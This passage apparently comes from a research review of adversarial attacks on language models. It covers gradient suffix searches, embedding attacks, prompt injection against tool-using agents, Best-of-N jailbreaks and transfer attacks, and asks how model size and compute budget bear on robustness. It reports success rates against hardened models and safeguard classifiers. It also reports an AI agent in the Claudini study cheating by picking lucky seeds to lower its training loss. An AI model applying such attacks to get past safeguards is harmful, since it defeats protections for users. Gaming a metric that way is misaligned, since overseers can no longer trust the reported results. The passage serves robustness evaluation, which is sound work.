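Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove more generally that text prompts of limited length cannot make a model with fixed weights solve every task. Earlier work had shown that free vectors can make a suitable model memorise any finite set of answers. They also prove that deciding whether a working text prompt exists is NP-complete. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, quickly in every case. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so the proof does not show that typical jailbreaks are hard to find.

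A more direct test is to turn a working embedding back into text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines a conversion that replaces each vector with the token whose embedding matches it most closely. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tried this with an attack that keeps a model writing until it reaches a 4,000-token limit. The embeddings worked, but the nearest tokens consistently failed because the conversion changed the vectors too much for the attack to work. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "brittle" because such attacks need this kind of conversion.

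One reason is that free vectors often lie far from any token. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites an earlier finding that optimised vectors fall outside the normal range of token embeddings. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) found that vectors encoding speech for a language model had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 to the nearest token, where 1 means the same direction. For real tokens, the similarity to the nearest other token was 0.55 to 0.63. The speech vectors show how far from real tokens a usable input can be, although they were not attacks.

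Keeping attacks close to real tokens does not solve the problem. The successful attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* barely changed the direction or length of the embeddings they started with. Converting the resulting vectors to the nearest tokens would presumably give back the original request, which the model refuses.

If rounding an embedding attack to the nearest tokens fails, other text might still work, because rounding is a very weak search. Results on Llama 2 7B give some reason to take embedding attacks seriously. They succeeded on all requests when GCG succeeded on 56%, and an improved version of GCG later succeeded on 89.6% of a different set. Many of the earlier failures on text therefore probably happened because the search missed text that would have worked. Llama 2 7B is only one older model with 7 billion parameters, and the same may not hold for a larger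 or better-trained one.

### Embedding attacks across model sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked Pythia models of five sizes through their embeddings, trying to make them write a random sequence of tokens. Fort measured how many output tokens attackers could dictate, with a 50% chance of success, for each embedding vector they were free to change.

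| Pythia model | Numbers in each vector | Output tokens controlled per vector | Numbers needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |

Larger models were mostly easier to control, because their longer vectors give the attacker more numbers to adjust. The attacker needed between 15 and 25 numbers per output token, with no steady trend across model sizes. Kuratov and colleagues similarly found that the longest passage one vector could reproduce grew from 512 tokens on the 1B Llama model to 1,024 on the 3B and 1,568 on the 8B. In both studies, the 2.8B Pythia model was an exception, with less capacity than the 1.4B one.

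These results are evidence against the idea that larger models are harder to control through any kind of input. They provide little evidence about refusal, because the Pythia models had no safety training and neither study involved requests for forbidden content. Fort tested token swaps only on the 70M model, where the attacker needed about eight input tokens to control one output token, so the study can't show how text attacks change with model size.

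No published study appears to have run embedding attacks on several sizes of one safety-trained family. A useful study would limit the attacker to changing a fixed share of each embedding vector, so that success did not reach 100% at every size, and would run GCG on the same requests. If the embedding attack worked equally well at every size while GCG's success fell, the larger models would still be capable of the forbidden behaviour. GCG might be failing because fewer texts trigger that behaviour or because those texts are harder to find. Running GCG on problems with known solutions at the same sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

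## What stronger search methods find on the same models

If GCG fails on a large model only because it searches badly, a better search on the same weights should succeed more often. Researchers have proposed dozens of improvements to GCG since 2023, and in 2026 AI agents began to design search methods too.

### Search methods since GCG

Most successors to GCG still swap individual tokens, but they choose the swaps or the goal differently. *TAO-Attack* ranks swaps first by how well they align with the direction that lowers the loss, then by distance. On Llama 2 7B, this change alone raised GCG's success rate from 55% to 65%. The full method also penalises refusals and reached 90% to 100% from three starting suffixes. I-GCG reached 60% to 65% from the same suffixes and took more than twice as many steps.

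Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* that GCG is slow to make the first target token likely. After 100 steps on Llama 2 7B, the loss on that token was still above 10, which means a probability below 0.005%. Their method, DeGCG, optimizes for the first token alone, then for the whole target. It brought the first token's loss close to zero within 100 steps. With 500 steps in total for each method, GCG succeeded on 19.5% of new requests and DeGCG on 39.0%.

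On Mistral 7B, where GCG already succeeded 84.4% of the time, DeGCG did no better. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 65 percentage points to 45, although neither model had changed. The gap between a small model and a large one could shrink in the same way if GCG succeeds less often on the large one.

Longer suffixes are harder to search. On OpenChat 7B, increasing the suffix length from 20 tokens to 100 lowered GCG's success rate from 69.4% to 56.0%, but raised the rate from 79.2% to 90.6% for a version of DeGCG that alternates between its two goals.

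*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) swaps tokens the way GCG does, but runs many short searches and continues the most promising ones, because GCG's results depend on its starting point.

Continuous relaxations such as Soft-GCG, which uses blends of tokens, let gradient descent adjust a suffix gradually. ADC, a 2024 method of this kind, starts with blends of many tokens and reduces the number in each blend as the model gets more of the target right. These methods can be much faster than GCG. Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes on Llama 2 7B, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and that it also scored higher, though their judge only checked for refusal phrases.

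Gradient-free methods change the attack at random, or have another language model rewrite it, and keep what works. RL-Hammer trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever one of its prompt injections works. *PISmith* (2026) compares several such attacks on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions planted in its data. Three methods that search for each injection separately succeeded 11%, 16% and 21% of the time on average. RL-Hammer reached 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten, and PISmith's own reinforcement-learning attack did better still.

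### Forcing random tokens

Some of these gains come from a better goal, such as concentrating on the first token, and some from a better search toward the same goal. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, tried to measure search alone. They collected 33 published methods, of which 21 swap tokens directly, 8 use continuous relaxations and 4 use no gradients. They then removed most of the parts specific to jailbreaks, such as penalties for refusal.

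Each method had to find 15 tokens that would make a model write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The model received no harmful request, so it had nothing to refuse, and a random target has no natural opening for the attack to exploit. The task is also a kind of known-solution test because, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, an instruction to repeat the target would solve it, although no method finds such an instruction in practice.

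Every run had a budget of 10^17 FLOPs. Running a model once takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so a 7-billion-parameter model processing 25 tokens uses about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs per candidate. The budget therefore covers roughly 290,000 candidates, close to GCG's usual 256,000.

The table gives the average loss per target token on new targets. "Tuned" means that Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings, chose the method's settings after trying 100 configurations.

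| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1.78 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 7.62 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 0.27 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 8.62 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Best earlier method, untuned | 2.15 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 4.05 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG, tuned | 1.68 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 5.32 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 1.86 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 2.24 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
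| Agent-designed method (v82) | 1.41 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG reached a loss of 7.62, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.05% for each target token. The agent-designed method reached a loss of 0.27, which corresponds to about 76%, so GCG's result was far from the best achievable with this budget.

With tuning alone, GCG performed as well as the best of its untuned successors. Comparing a new method with GCG at default settings may therefore measure little more than how much effort went into tuning.

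No method was best on every model. The agent-designed method did no better than ordinary GCG on Llama 2 7B, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. ADC had by far the lowest loss on Gemma 2 2B but did worse than GCG on Qwen2.5 7B. Those two models differ enormously under ADC, but the agent-designed method reverses their order.

GCG's loss was lowest on the only 2B model, as one would expect if search gets harder with size. But the models come from different families and generations, and a fixed number of FLOPs allows roughly three times as many GCG steps on the smallest model.

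A method that ranks low on this test may still be an effective jailbreak. DeGCG's average loss was 5.33, worse than GCG's, probably because a random target has no first word that makes the rest likely. The four gradient-free methods all had average losses above 10, but they were run without the prompt templates, prepared suffixes and judges that some of them depend on.

### What the AI agents changed

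In the main experiment, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the company's coding tool. It read the code and results of existing methods, wrote a new method, tested it on a computing cluster and used the result to plan the next one. It never wrote attack text itself. The agent worked on Qwen2.5 7B, then Llama 2 7B, then Gemma 7B, with five random targets for each.

By its sixth experiment, the agent had reached a lower loss on the training targets than Optuna reached in 100 trials of each of 25 methods. Its best methods combined ADC with a trick from earlier work on GCG. The trick shrinks the gradient at the model's normalisation layers, so more of the signal travels through the direct connections between layers. The agent also changed the learning rate and the number of parallel searches. In a separate run, an agent using Kimi K2.6 found the same combination with different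 settings.

Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm in the results, which they call a lower bound on what research agents can do. This lack of novelty makes the earlier failed attacks seem weaker as evidence of robustness. Both of the combined methods dated from 2024, so low success rates reported since then could simply mean that nobody had combined and tuned them. Doing so was also inexpensive, as each single-agent run used five data-centre graphics processors and a subscription costing between $20 and $200.

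The agents also cheated. In one run, after the agent ran out of real improvements, it searched for lucky random seeds and started from suffixes it had already found. This cut the training loss to 0.028 but did not help on new targets, so only results on targets the agent never saw are evidence of better search.

### Two models built to resist attack

Panfilov and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons about a message under a given safety policy and labels it safe or unsafe. The attacker added a suffix to requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, aiming to make the model skip its reasoning and label the request safe. The best earlier method succeeded 48% of the time and the best new one 80%. Here the agents had practised on the same model, but not on the requests used in the final test.

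The agent developed its new methods only on random tokens, and they were then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of the model in *PISmith*'s tests. Each of 50 test cases paired a user's instruction with a document containing a planted command and a 20-token suffix. The attack succeeded if the model printed the word "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time and the best new one 100%. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so it could not have found a trick specific to either.

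The estimated success rates of earlier methods have risen too. The first version of *Claudini* reported rates of 10% or less for GCG and three of its successors on the safeguard model, and 56% for the best earlier method on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The version accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports just under 50% for existing methods on the safeguard model. A reader of the first version could reasonably have thought that both models withstood known attacks much better than they do.

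### The 8B and 70B versions of Meta-SecAlign

The best new methods succeeded 84% to 92% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B and 100% of the time on the 70B version. Attacks on the larger model had ten times the compute budget, which allowed roughly the same number of steps because the model is nearly nine times the size. With about equal numbers of steps, the larger model was no harder to attack. The next section considers whether this comparison is fair.

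A better search found a working input for all 50 test cases on the 70B model, including the 18% that the best earlier method had missed. This is the clearest published case of a large model that appeared robust until a better search was used.

The comparison is much weaker as evidence that size makes models easier to attack. A result of 92% means four failures in 50, so the gap from 100% could be chance. The 8B model also ran at normal precision, while the 70B model was compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may have changed how it responds to attacks. And two sizes from one family are too few to show the trend between or beyond them.

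The task was also easy, because the attacker only needed the model to print one short word and the planted text already asked for it in plain language. Many of the suffixes contained readable fragments that resembled further instructions to print the word. A larger model might obey these fragments more readily because it follows instructions better, which would offset any gain in resistance.

Finally, the attack did not include a check that its suffixes would stay the same when converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only type text might not be able to reproduce every success.

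### A harder target on the same 70B model

In October 2026, Shilov, Yang and colleagues, including five of Claudini's authors, ran a stricter test in *Heads of Security* (2026). It required the model to make a complete tool call, such as changing who may read a private note. They converted each suffix to text, fed it back to the model and carried out whatever action followed. *Learning to Inject* (2026) makes the related point that GCG optimizes for words of agreement, while a successful injection needs a correctly structured tool call.

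The team mainly wanted to test a defence, also called Heads of Security (HoS). It lets each of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, give less weight to untrusted text. To attack it, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improve one of the Claudini methods through 50 versions. They chose the 38th, V38, because it worked on three of the six development cases. An earlier version had reached a lower loss (0.245 against 0.344) but produced no successful tool calls.

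The table compares four attacks on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, each tested on the same 100 goals. An attack counted as successful if the model's first tool call used the attacker's chosen tool.

| Attack | Access | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B with HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of injections | None needed | 0% | 0% |
| RL-Hammer, best attacker | Black-box | 97% | 10% |
| Claudini method before the changes | White-box | 31% | 2% |
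| V38 | White-box | 95% | 90% |

The two white-box attacks had the same budget of 10^17 FLOPs per goal. Against HoS, the weights and goals were also the same, so the rise from 2% to 90% came entirely from a better search. The attack that reached 2% had been among the best available a few months earlier, so a state-of-the-art attack is not necessarily an adequate search.

RL-Hammer probably failed against HoS because it had little reward to learn from, a situation that resembles the flat toy model. An attacker trained directly on the defended model earned a reward on only about 3% of its training attempts. An attacker trained on another version of GPT-OSS-20B did better against HoS.

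Some differences between the models remained with a better search. V38 needed about three times as much compute to succeed on half the goals with HoS as without it, even though the agent had designed V38 to beat HoS. HoS therefore did improve robustness, but by far less than one would infer from the gap between 2% and 31%.

Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, and their GCG jailbreaks succeeded 4.0% of the time. Their attack had to overcome refusals of harmful requests, so their figure and V38's don't measure the same thing. Still, V38's results make it hard to argue that suffixes have little effect on this model.

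Results on the 70B models were lower. Shilov and colleagues ran V38 with up to 5 × 10^18 FLOPs per case on 20 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with email, banking and similar tools.

| Target | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with HoS | 7 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 6 |

Claudini's 100% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B does not carry over to harder goals. V38 succeeded on only 6 of 20 cases, even with five times the budget and a suffix six times as long. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

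V38's success rate on AgentDojo was also lower on Llama 3.3 70B (60%) than on GPT-OSS-20B (82%). The budget for Llama was fifty times larger, but this allowed only about twice as many steps because GPT-OSS-20B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Size could be part of the reason for the lower success rate, but the agent had developed V38 on GPT-OSS-20B, and the test cases differed. The Llama result of 12 successes out of 20 is also compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

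A different kind of attack, RL-Hammer, did much better against the same hardened model, Meta-SecAlign-70B. It succeeded on 82% of the 100 tool-use goals, compared with 5% for fixed injections. These goals were easier than AgentDojo's, because the model only had to choose the attacker's tool for the attack to succeed. Still, the result shows that Meta-SecAlign-70B does not resist tool-call injections in general. It is also now more likely that some of V38's 14 failures occurred because the search missed an injection that would have worked.

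The order was reversed with HoS on Llama 3.3 70B, where RL-Hammer succeeded on 1% of its goals and V38 succeeded on 7 of its 20. Testing with either attack alone would have made one of the two defences look much better than it is.

### Large models that still resist

Some large models have withstood an improved method. Soft-GCG, for example, scored 0% on the 12B Gemma 3 model. But that was a short run of a single method, and a continuous relaxation can do very well on one model and badly on another, as ADC did on random tokens. No published study appears to have tried the Claudini methods on the larger Gemma 3 models. Doing so would take fairly little compute and would help show whether the 0% reflects a robust model or a weak attack.

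These methods mostly can't be used on the strongest models, because their developers don't release the weights. Black-box attacks can still improve on a fixed list. Shilov and colleagues trained RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's closed models, and raised success on the 100 tool-use goals from 0% to 36%. The other 64 goals might have no working injection, or the attacker might have had too little reward to learn from, as it did with HoS. White-box search could help distinguish these explanations, but only OpenAI can run it on Luna. OpenAI has not published Luna's size, so the result can't directly show how scale affects robustness.

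## Comparing models of different size at a fair attack budget

Panfilov and colleagues allowed 10^17 FLOPs for each attack on the 8B Meta-SecAlign and 10^18 for each attack on the 70B version. Whether that is fair depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Using the same number of search steps for both models shows whether the search makes as much progress on the larger one, while using the same number of FLOPs shows what an attacker can achieve with the same amount of compute. This choice can change which model looks more robust.

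### Four units of effort

Researchers measure attack effort in search steps, queries, FLOPs, or FLOPs as a share of the target's pretraining compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to read one token and about 6N to train on one. The table applies these rules to GCG's usual search of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. It assumes that each candidate is 100 tokens long, including the request and the target answer, and that both models were trained on 10 trillion tokens.

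| Unit | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps | 500 | 500 |
| Queries | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| FLOPs | 4.1 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.000085% | 0.000085% |

The same search takes almost nine times as many FLOPs on the larger model, but is exactly the same size when measured in the other three units. Its share of pretraining compute is equal for both models because attack compute and training compute are both proportional to N, which cancels out.

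Query count is a suitable measure of attack budget when the attacker uses a hosted model, pays for each reply and may lose the account if the provider notices. It can mislead when the attacker has the weights, because some attacks run parts of the model many times for each reply they request. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) therefore reports replies, FLOPs and seconds per successful attack.

### What a fixed number of FLOPs buys

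For the 8B model in the example, evaluating one candidate requires 2 × 8 billion × 100 = 1.6 × 10^12 FLOPs, and a step of 512 candidates requires about 8.2 × 10^14. For the 70B model, the same step requires about 7.2 × 10^15.

| Budget | Steps on the 8B model | Steps on the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOPs | about 120 | 14 |
| 10^18 FLOPs | about 1,220 | about 140 |

Suppose the search needs 100 steps to break the 8B model but only 20 to break the 70B one. Each step takes more compute on the larger model, so with a budget of 10^17 FLOPs per model, the search breaks the 8B model but runs out of compute before breaking the 70B one. The 70B model then looks more robust, even though breaking it would take a fifth as many steps.

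Under these assumptions, Panfilov and colleagues' tenfold increase in budget gives roughly 120 steps against 140. This comparison fairly tests whether the search works as well on the larger model, and it did. It doesn't show that the larger model takes as little compute to break, since attacks on it could use up to ten times as much.

The estimate leaves out several factors, most of which hardly affect the comparison. Computing the gradient takes about as much work as evaluating three candidates, which adds 0.6% to a step. A program can also save its work on the text before the suffix and reuse it for every candidate. If only 40 of the 100 tokens need fresh work, the same budget allows two and a half times as many steps on both models. This advantage is largely lost when the attack text comes first, and Howe and colleagues ran their version of that attack with only one random seed because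 it took so much computation.

Other omissions matter more:

- **Memory.** At 16 bits per weight, a 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor can hold. An 8B model takes up 16.
- **Checking replies.** GCG's loss needs only a short target, but finding out whether an attack worked means generating a full reply and often running a judge model too.
- **Inactive parameters.** Some models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates the cost of a step.
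- **Preparation.** Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, point out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as zero FLOPs.

Developing an attack method can take far more compute than running one attack. The main agent run in *Claudini* included 500 trial attacks, which used up to 5 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 500 times the budget of one attack, not counting the compute for the agent itself. Anyone who later uses the finished method doesn't have to repeat this work.

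### How success rises with compute

Testing at a single budget doesn't show how attack success changes with compute. Howe and colleagues recorded how often attacks on their classifiers had succeeded after different amounts of compute. The success rate rose smoothly with compute for every model size and attack they tested.

Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps to reach a given success rate than attacks on smaller ones, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. In both families, attacking larger models always took more FLOPs. A researcher studying Qwen2.5 would therefore conclude that size helps when counting FLOPs but see little effect when counting steps. The extra FLOPs for Qwen2.5 mostly reflect the compute needed to run a bigger model.

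Howe and colleagues divided the attack's FLOPs by the model's pretraining FLOPs to correct for the extra compute each attack step takes on a larger model. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so for that family this ratio is equivalent to counting attack steps. On spam detection, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. For the largest Pythia model, that is about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, which a graphics processor running at an effective 10^14 FLOPs per second would complete in under four minutes.

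The conversion is less certain for Qwen2.5, because Alibaba has not published how many tokens each size trained on. Howe and colleagues estimated 18 trillion for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for the others. By these estimates, the same number of attack steps uses a 1.7 times smaller share of training compute on the 0.5B model, so that model appears to take relatively less compute to attack even if every size needs the same number of steps. They also corrected the FLOP count for the largest Pythia model, which a bug had made too low when the evaluation ran on several processors.

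They then fitted a straight line to each curve, using the odds of success:

log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(compute) + b

The slope a measures how much the attacker gains from using more compute. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With a slope of 1, ten times the compute raises that to about 9%, and a hundred times raises it to about 50%. With a slope of 0.5, the same increases give only 3% and 9%. If a larger model has a shallower slope than a smaller one, its advantage in the compute needed to attack it grows with the success rate the attacker wants. If the slopes are equal, the advantage is the same factor at every success rate.

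Larger models often had shallower slopes, but this depended on the task and the attack. In the table, the "helpful" task is to pick the more helpful of two conversations, the "harmless" task is to pick the less harmful one, and the PasswordMatch task is to decide whether two strings are the same.

| Attack and family | Shallower on larger models | Little effect or unclear | Steeper on larger models |
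|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Pythia | Film reviews, spam, helpful, harmless | PasswordMatch, WordLength | |
| RandomToken, Pythia | Film reviews, spam, helpful, harmless, PasswordMatch | | WordLength |
| BEAST, Pythia | Harmless | | Spam |
| GCG, Qwen2.5 | Spam | Harmless | |
| BEAST, Qwen2.5 | Harmless | | Spam |

On Spam, extra compute helps GCG less as the classifiers get larger, but it helps BEAST more on the same classifiers. The slope, or how much an attack gains from extra compute, therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, so a conclusion about size drawn from one attack may not hold for another.

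### Repeated attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known curve of this kind, using an attack that involves no search. The attack randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds noise in each harmful request, and sends up to 10,000 versions until one gets a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the 159 requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run of 100 attempts cost $9 and succeeded on 50%.

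These models are now old, but the shape of the curve still matters. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts N:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The exponent b was similar for many of the models, but a varied a lot. A curve through the two Sonnet figures has a = 3.2 and b = 0.28. It predicts 75% at 6,000 attempts, close to the reported 74%. The table compares this curve with that of an invented model with the same b and twice the a.

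| Attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fitted curve | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 61% |

The gap in success rates shrinks from 24 percentage points to 17 as the budget grows, but the invented model needs about 12 times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. That ratio describes the whole curve, unlike the gap in success rates, which holds only at the budget where it was measured. Hughes and colleagues did not compare several sizes of one model family, so their curves don't show how size affects either number.

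Hughes and colleagues also used the law to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts from the results of 1,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, though the forecasts were too low for the models that ended up most vulnerable. A few curves seemed to flatten at large N. The researchers attributed this to errors by the judge, which had ended some runs early by wrongly reporting successes that human graders later overturned.

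A curve of this shape can arise because some requests are easier than others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half of the requests and a 0.01% chance on the other half. The share of requests with at least one success is then 32% after 100 attempts per request, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. Nearly all the early successes are on the easy requests, but later increases come from the hard ones. A forecast for larger budgets therefore depends on the hard requests, which are the ones we learn least about from a short test.

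Newer work disagrees about how to fill in that missing part. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, which leads to a power law at large N. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law and finds that the exponent drifts as N grows. Biroli's five-parameter model contains fewer extremely hard requests, so attack failures eventually decline faster than any fixed power law predicts. Fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted success rates at 10,000. If Biroli is right, simple power-law forecasts overstate how safe models are against large attack budgets.

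However, the five parameters can't be used to rank the models by robustness, because Biroli mostly attacked by adding noise to the embeddings and set the noise strength separately for each model, so that the typical attempt succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. The statistical model also assumes that every request has some chance of success and counts requests on which no attack succeeded as hard, so it can't be used to tell whether some requests have no input that would work.

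These curves are not very informative if the attempts are copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that repeated attempts differ only if the attack, the target model or its defence has some randomness, and recommends counting the distinct replies. It also reports the expected number of queries to the first success, which is (M + 1)/(k + 1) for M attempts with k successes. Four successes in 100 attempts give about 20 queries. The reported median covers only requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so it can make either the weaker model or the one it is compared with look more robust than it is. A model that complies quickly with 5% of requests and never with the rest would look easier to break than one that complies slowly with 90%.

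Running an attack for more steps does not always add many successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used TAP, in which another language model rewrites a request over several rounds. On Fable 5, 247 of TAP's 477 successes came in the first round, and by the third round few new ones appeared. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 did not use rounds. For attacks like these, a larger budget may be better used on a different method than on more steps of the same one.

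### Whether cost counts as robustness

Nasr and colleagues would not call a larger model more robust just because it takes ten times as much compute to break. They assume an attacker with plenty of compute and ask whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They count the compute required as security only when it is on the scale needed to break cryptography, not when a cluster of graphics processors can break the defence in 24 hours.

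The attacks in this section take far less compute than breaking encryption by brute force. Trying every 128-bit encryption key would take about 3 × 10^38 guesses, while GCG's full search on the 70B model in the example takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, or about ten hours at an effective 10^14 FLOPs per second. Moving from 8B to 70B parameters adds about nine of those hours. It also takes almost nine times as much compute to serve every legitimate user, so the extra protection increases the defender's compute by the same factor as the attacker's.

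The compute measured for an attack is also only an upper bound on the compute required, because a better attack may need less. Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks by total FLOPs, including any helper models, and in their results the choice of attack changed which size of Llama 2 looked safer. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to the 7B model and 28% of requests to the 13B model, while PRS, a random search that starts from a prepared template and suffix, succeeded on 82% and 96%.

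Boreiko and colleagues count the attacker's FLOPs, but they do not treat a high FLOP count alone as robustness. They tested two filters that reject improbable-looking text, one based on counts of adjacent token pairs and the other on the target model's own probabilities. When PRS was adapted to each filter, it succeeded on 62% of 50 requests in both cases. The attack used a median of 5.2 × 10^16 FLOPs against the first filter and 2.3 × 10^17 against the second, which would take nine and 39 minutes at the speed assumed above. They call the second filter's apparent advantage a false sense of robustness because the same share of attacks gets through.

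There is still a good case for measuring how much effort an attack takes. Testers can break nearly every model with enough effort, so almost all models would fail a yes-or-no test, and it couldn't show progress. Real attackers have limited money, skill and patience. FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the dollar cost of attacks for this reason, and Biroli argues that defenders care most about how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Howe and colleagues compare models by the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, which lets them compare it with the compute used for adversarial training. On a hosted service, the number of queries can matter even when each one is cheap, because a user who sends 10,000 scrambled requests for the same dangerous recipe is easy to spot.

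That case is strongest when every attack has to start from scratch and the provider can monitor it. It is weak for downloadable models, because the provider can't monitor attacks and one universal suffix can work for many requests and many attackers. In either setting, the extra FLOPs needed to run a bigger model are poor evidence of robustness. It is better evidence if attacks need more steps or attempts, provided that this persists when researchers switch to a stronger attack. An attacker may also be able to avoid the larger model's extra compute by running the search on a smaller one.

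## Attacks carried over from smaller models

GCG needs gradients, so it can't run on most of the strongest models, whose developers don't release the weights. Testers therefore often run the search on a small open model, the source, and send the finished suffix to a large closed model, the target. This kind of transfer attack can also save compute when the target's weights are available.

Researchers still often test large models with attacks optimised on smaller ones. *TAO-Attack* tested four closed models with one suffix optimised on Vicuna 7B. The suffix succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The paper ran no search on any of the four closed models, so the low rates show only that this suffix usually failed on those three.

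A transfer test can show a trend with model size where none exists. Suppose a direct search breaks a 1B, an 8B and a 70B model on 60% of requests each, and suffixes made on the 1B model are half as successful on the 8B model and a tenth as successful on the 70B model. The measured success rates would be 60%, 30% and 6%, as if robustness grew with size. If the tester had made the suffixes on the 70B model instead, the 1B model might have looked the most robust.

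### Transfer rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues' results made transfer attacks popular. They optimised two suffixes jointly on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new harmful requests to closed models, with and without the suffixes.

| Target | Request alone | Best of the three suffixes | Any of four suffixes |
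|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth suffix made by joining them did. PaLM 2's figures also favor the attacker, because one harmful reply out of eight counted as a success.

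Transfer tests can easily mislead, as results from models now long out of date show. GPT-4 gave way less often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 almost never did, but Zou and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models were more robust. The attacks had been developed on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in part a copy of GPT-3.5. Work on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. A filter in Claude's chat interface may also have stopped some requests before they reached the model.

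Searching longer on the source models did not always make a suffix transfer better. In one run, success on the closed models rose while the loss on the source models fell steeply, but success then declined as the search continued. Zou and colleagues suggest the suffix was overfitting to the source models. A tester who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore pick one that transfers badly.

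Joining the three suffixes raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but on GPT-4 the joined suffix did worse than the best short one. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked the user to clarify, so some of the failed attacks were not refusals.

### What two models must share

In the toy example, 100 out of a million suffixes worked on each model. If the two sets of 100 were unrelated, a suffix that worked on one model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on the other. Transfer would almost always fail, even if a direct search broke both models easily. Frequent transfer therefore means that two models share weaknesses, but failed transfer gives little evidence of how many either has.

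A suffix can transfer between models with different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The suffix is text that any model can take as input, and Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models that split text into completely different tokens. But a different tokeniser may break up a combination of tokens that mattered on the source model.

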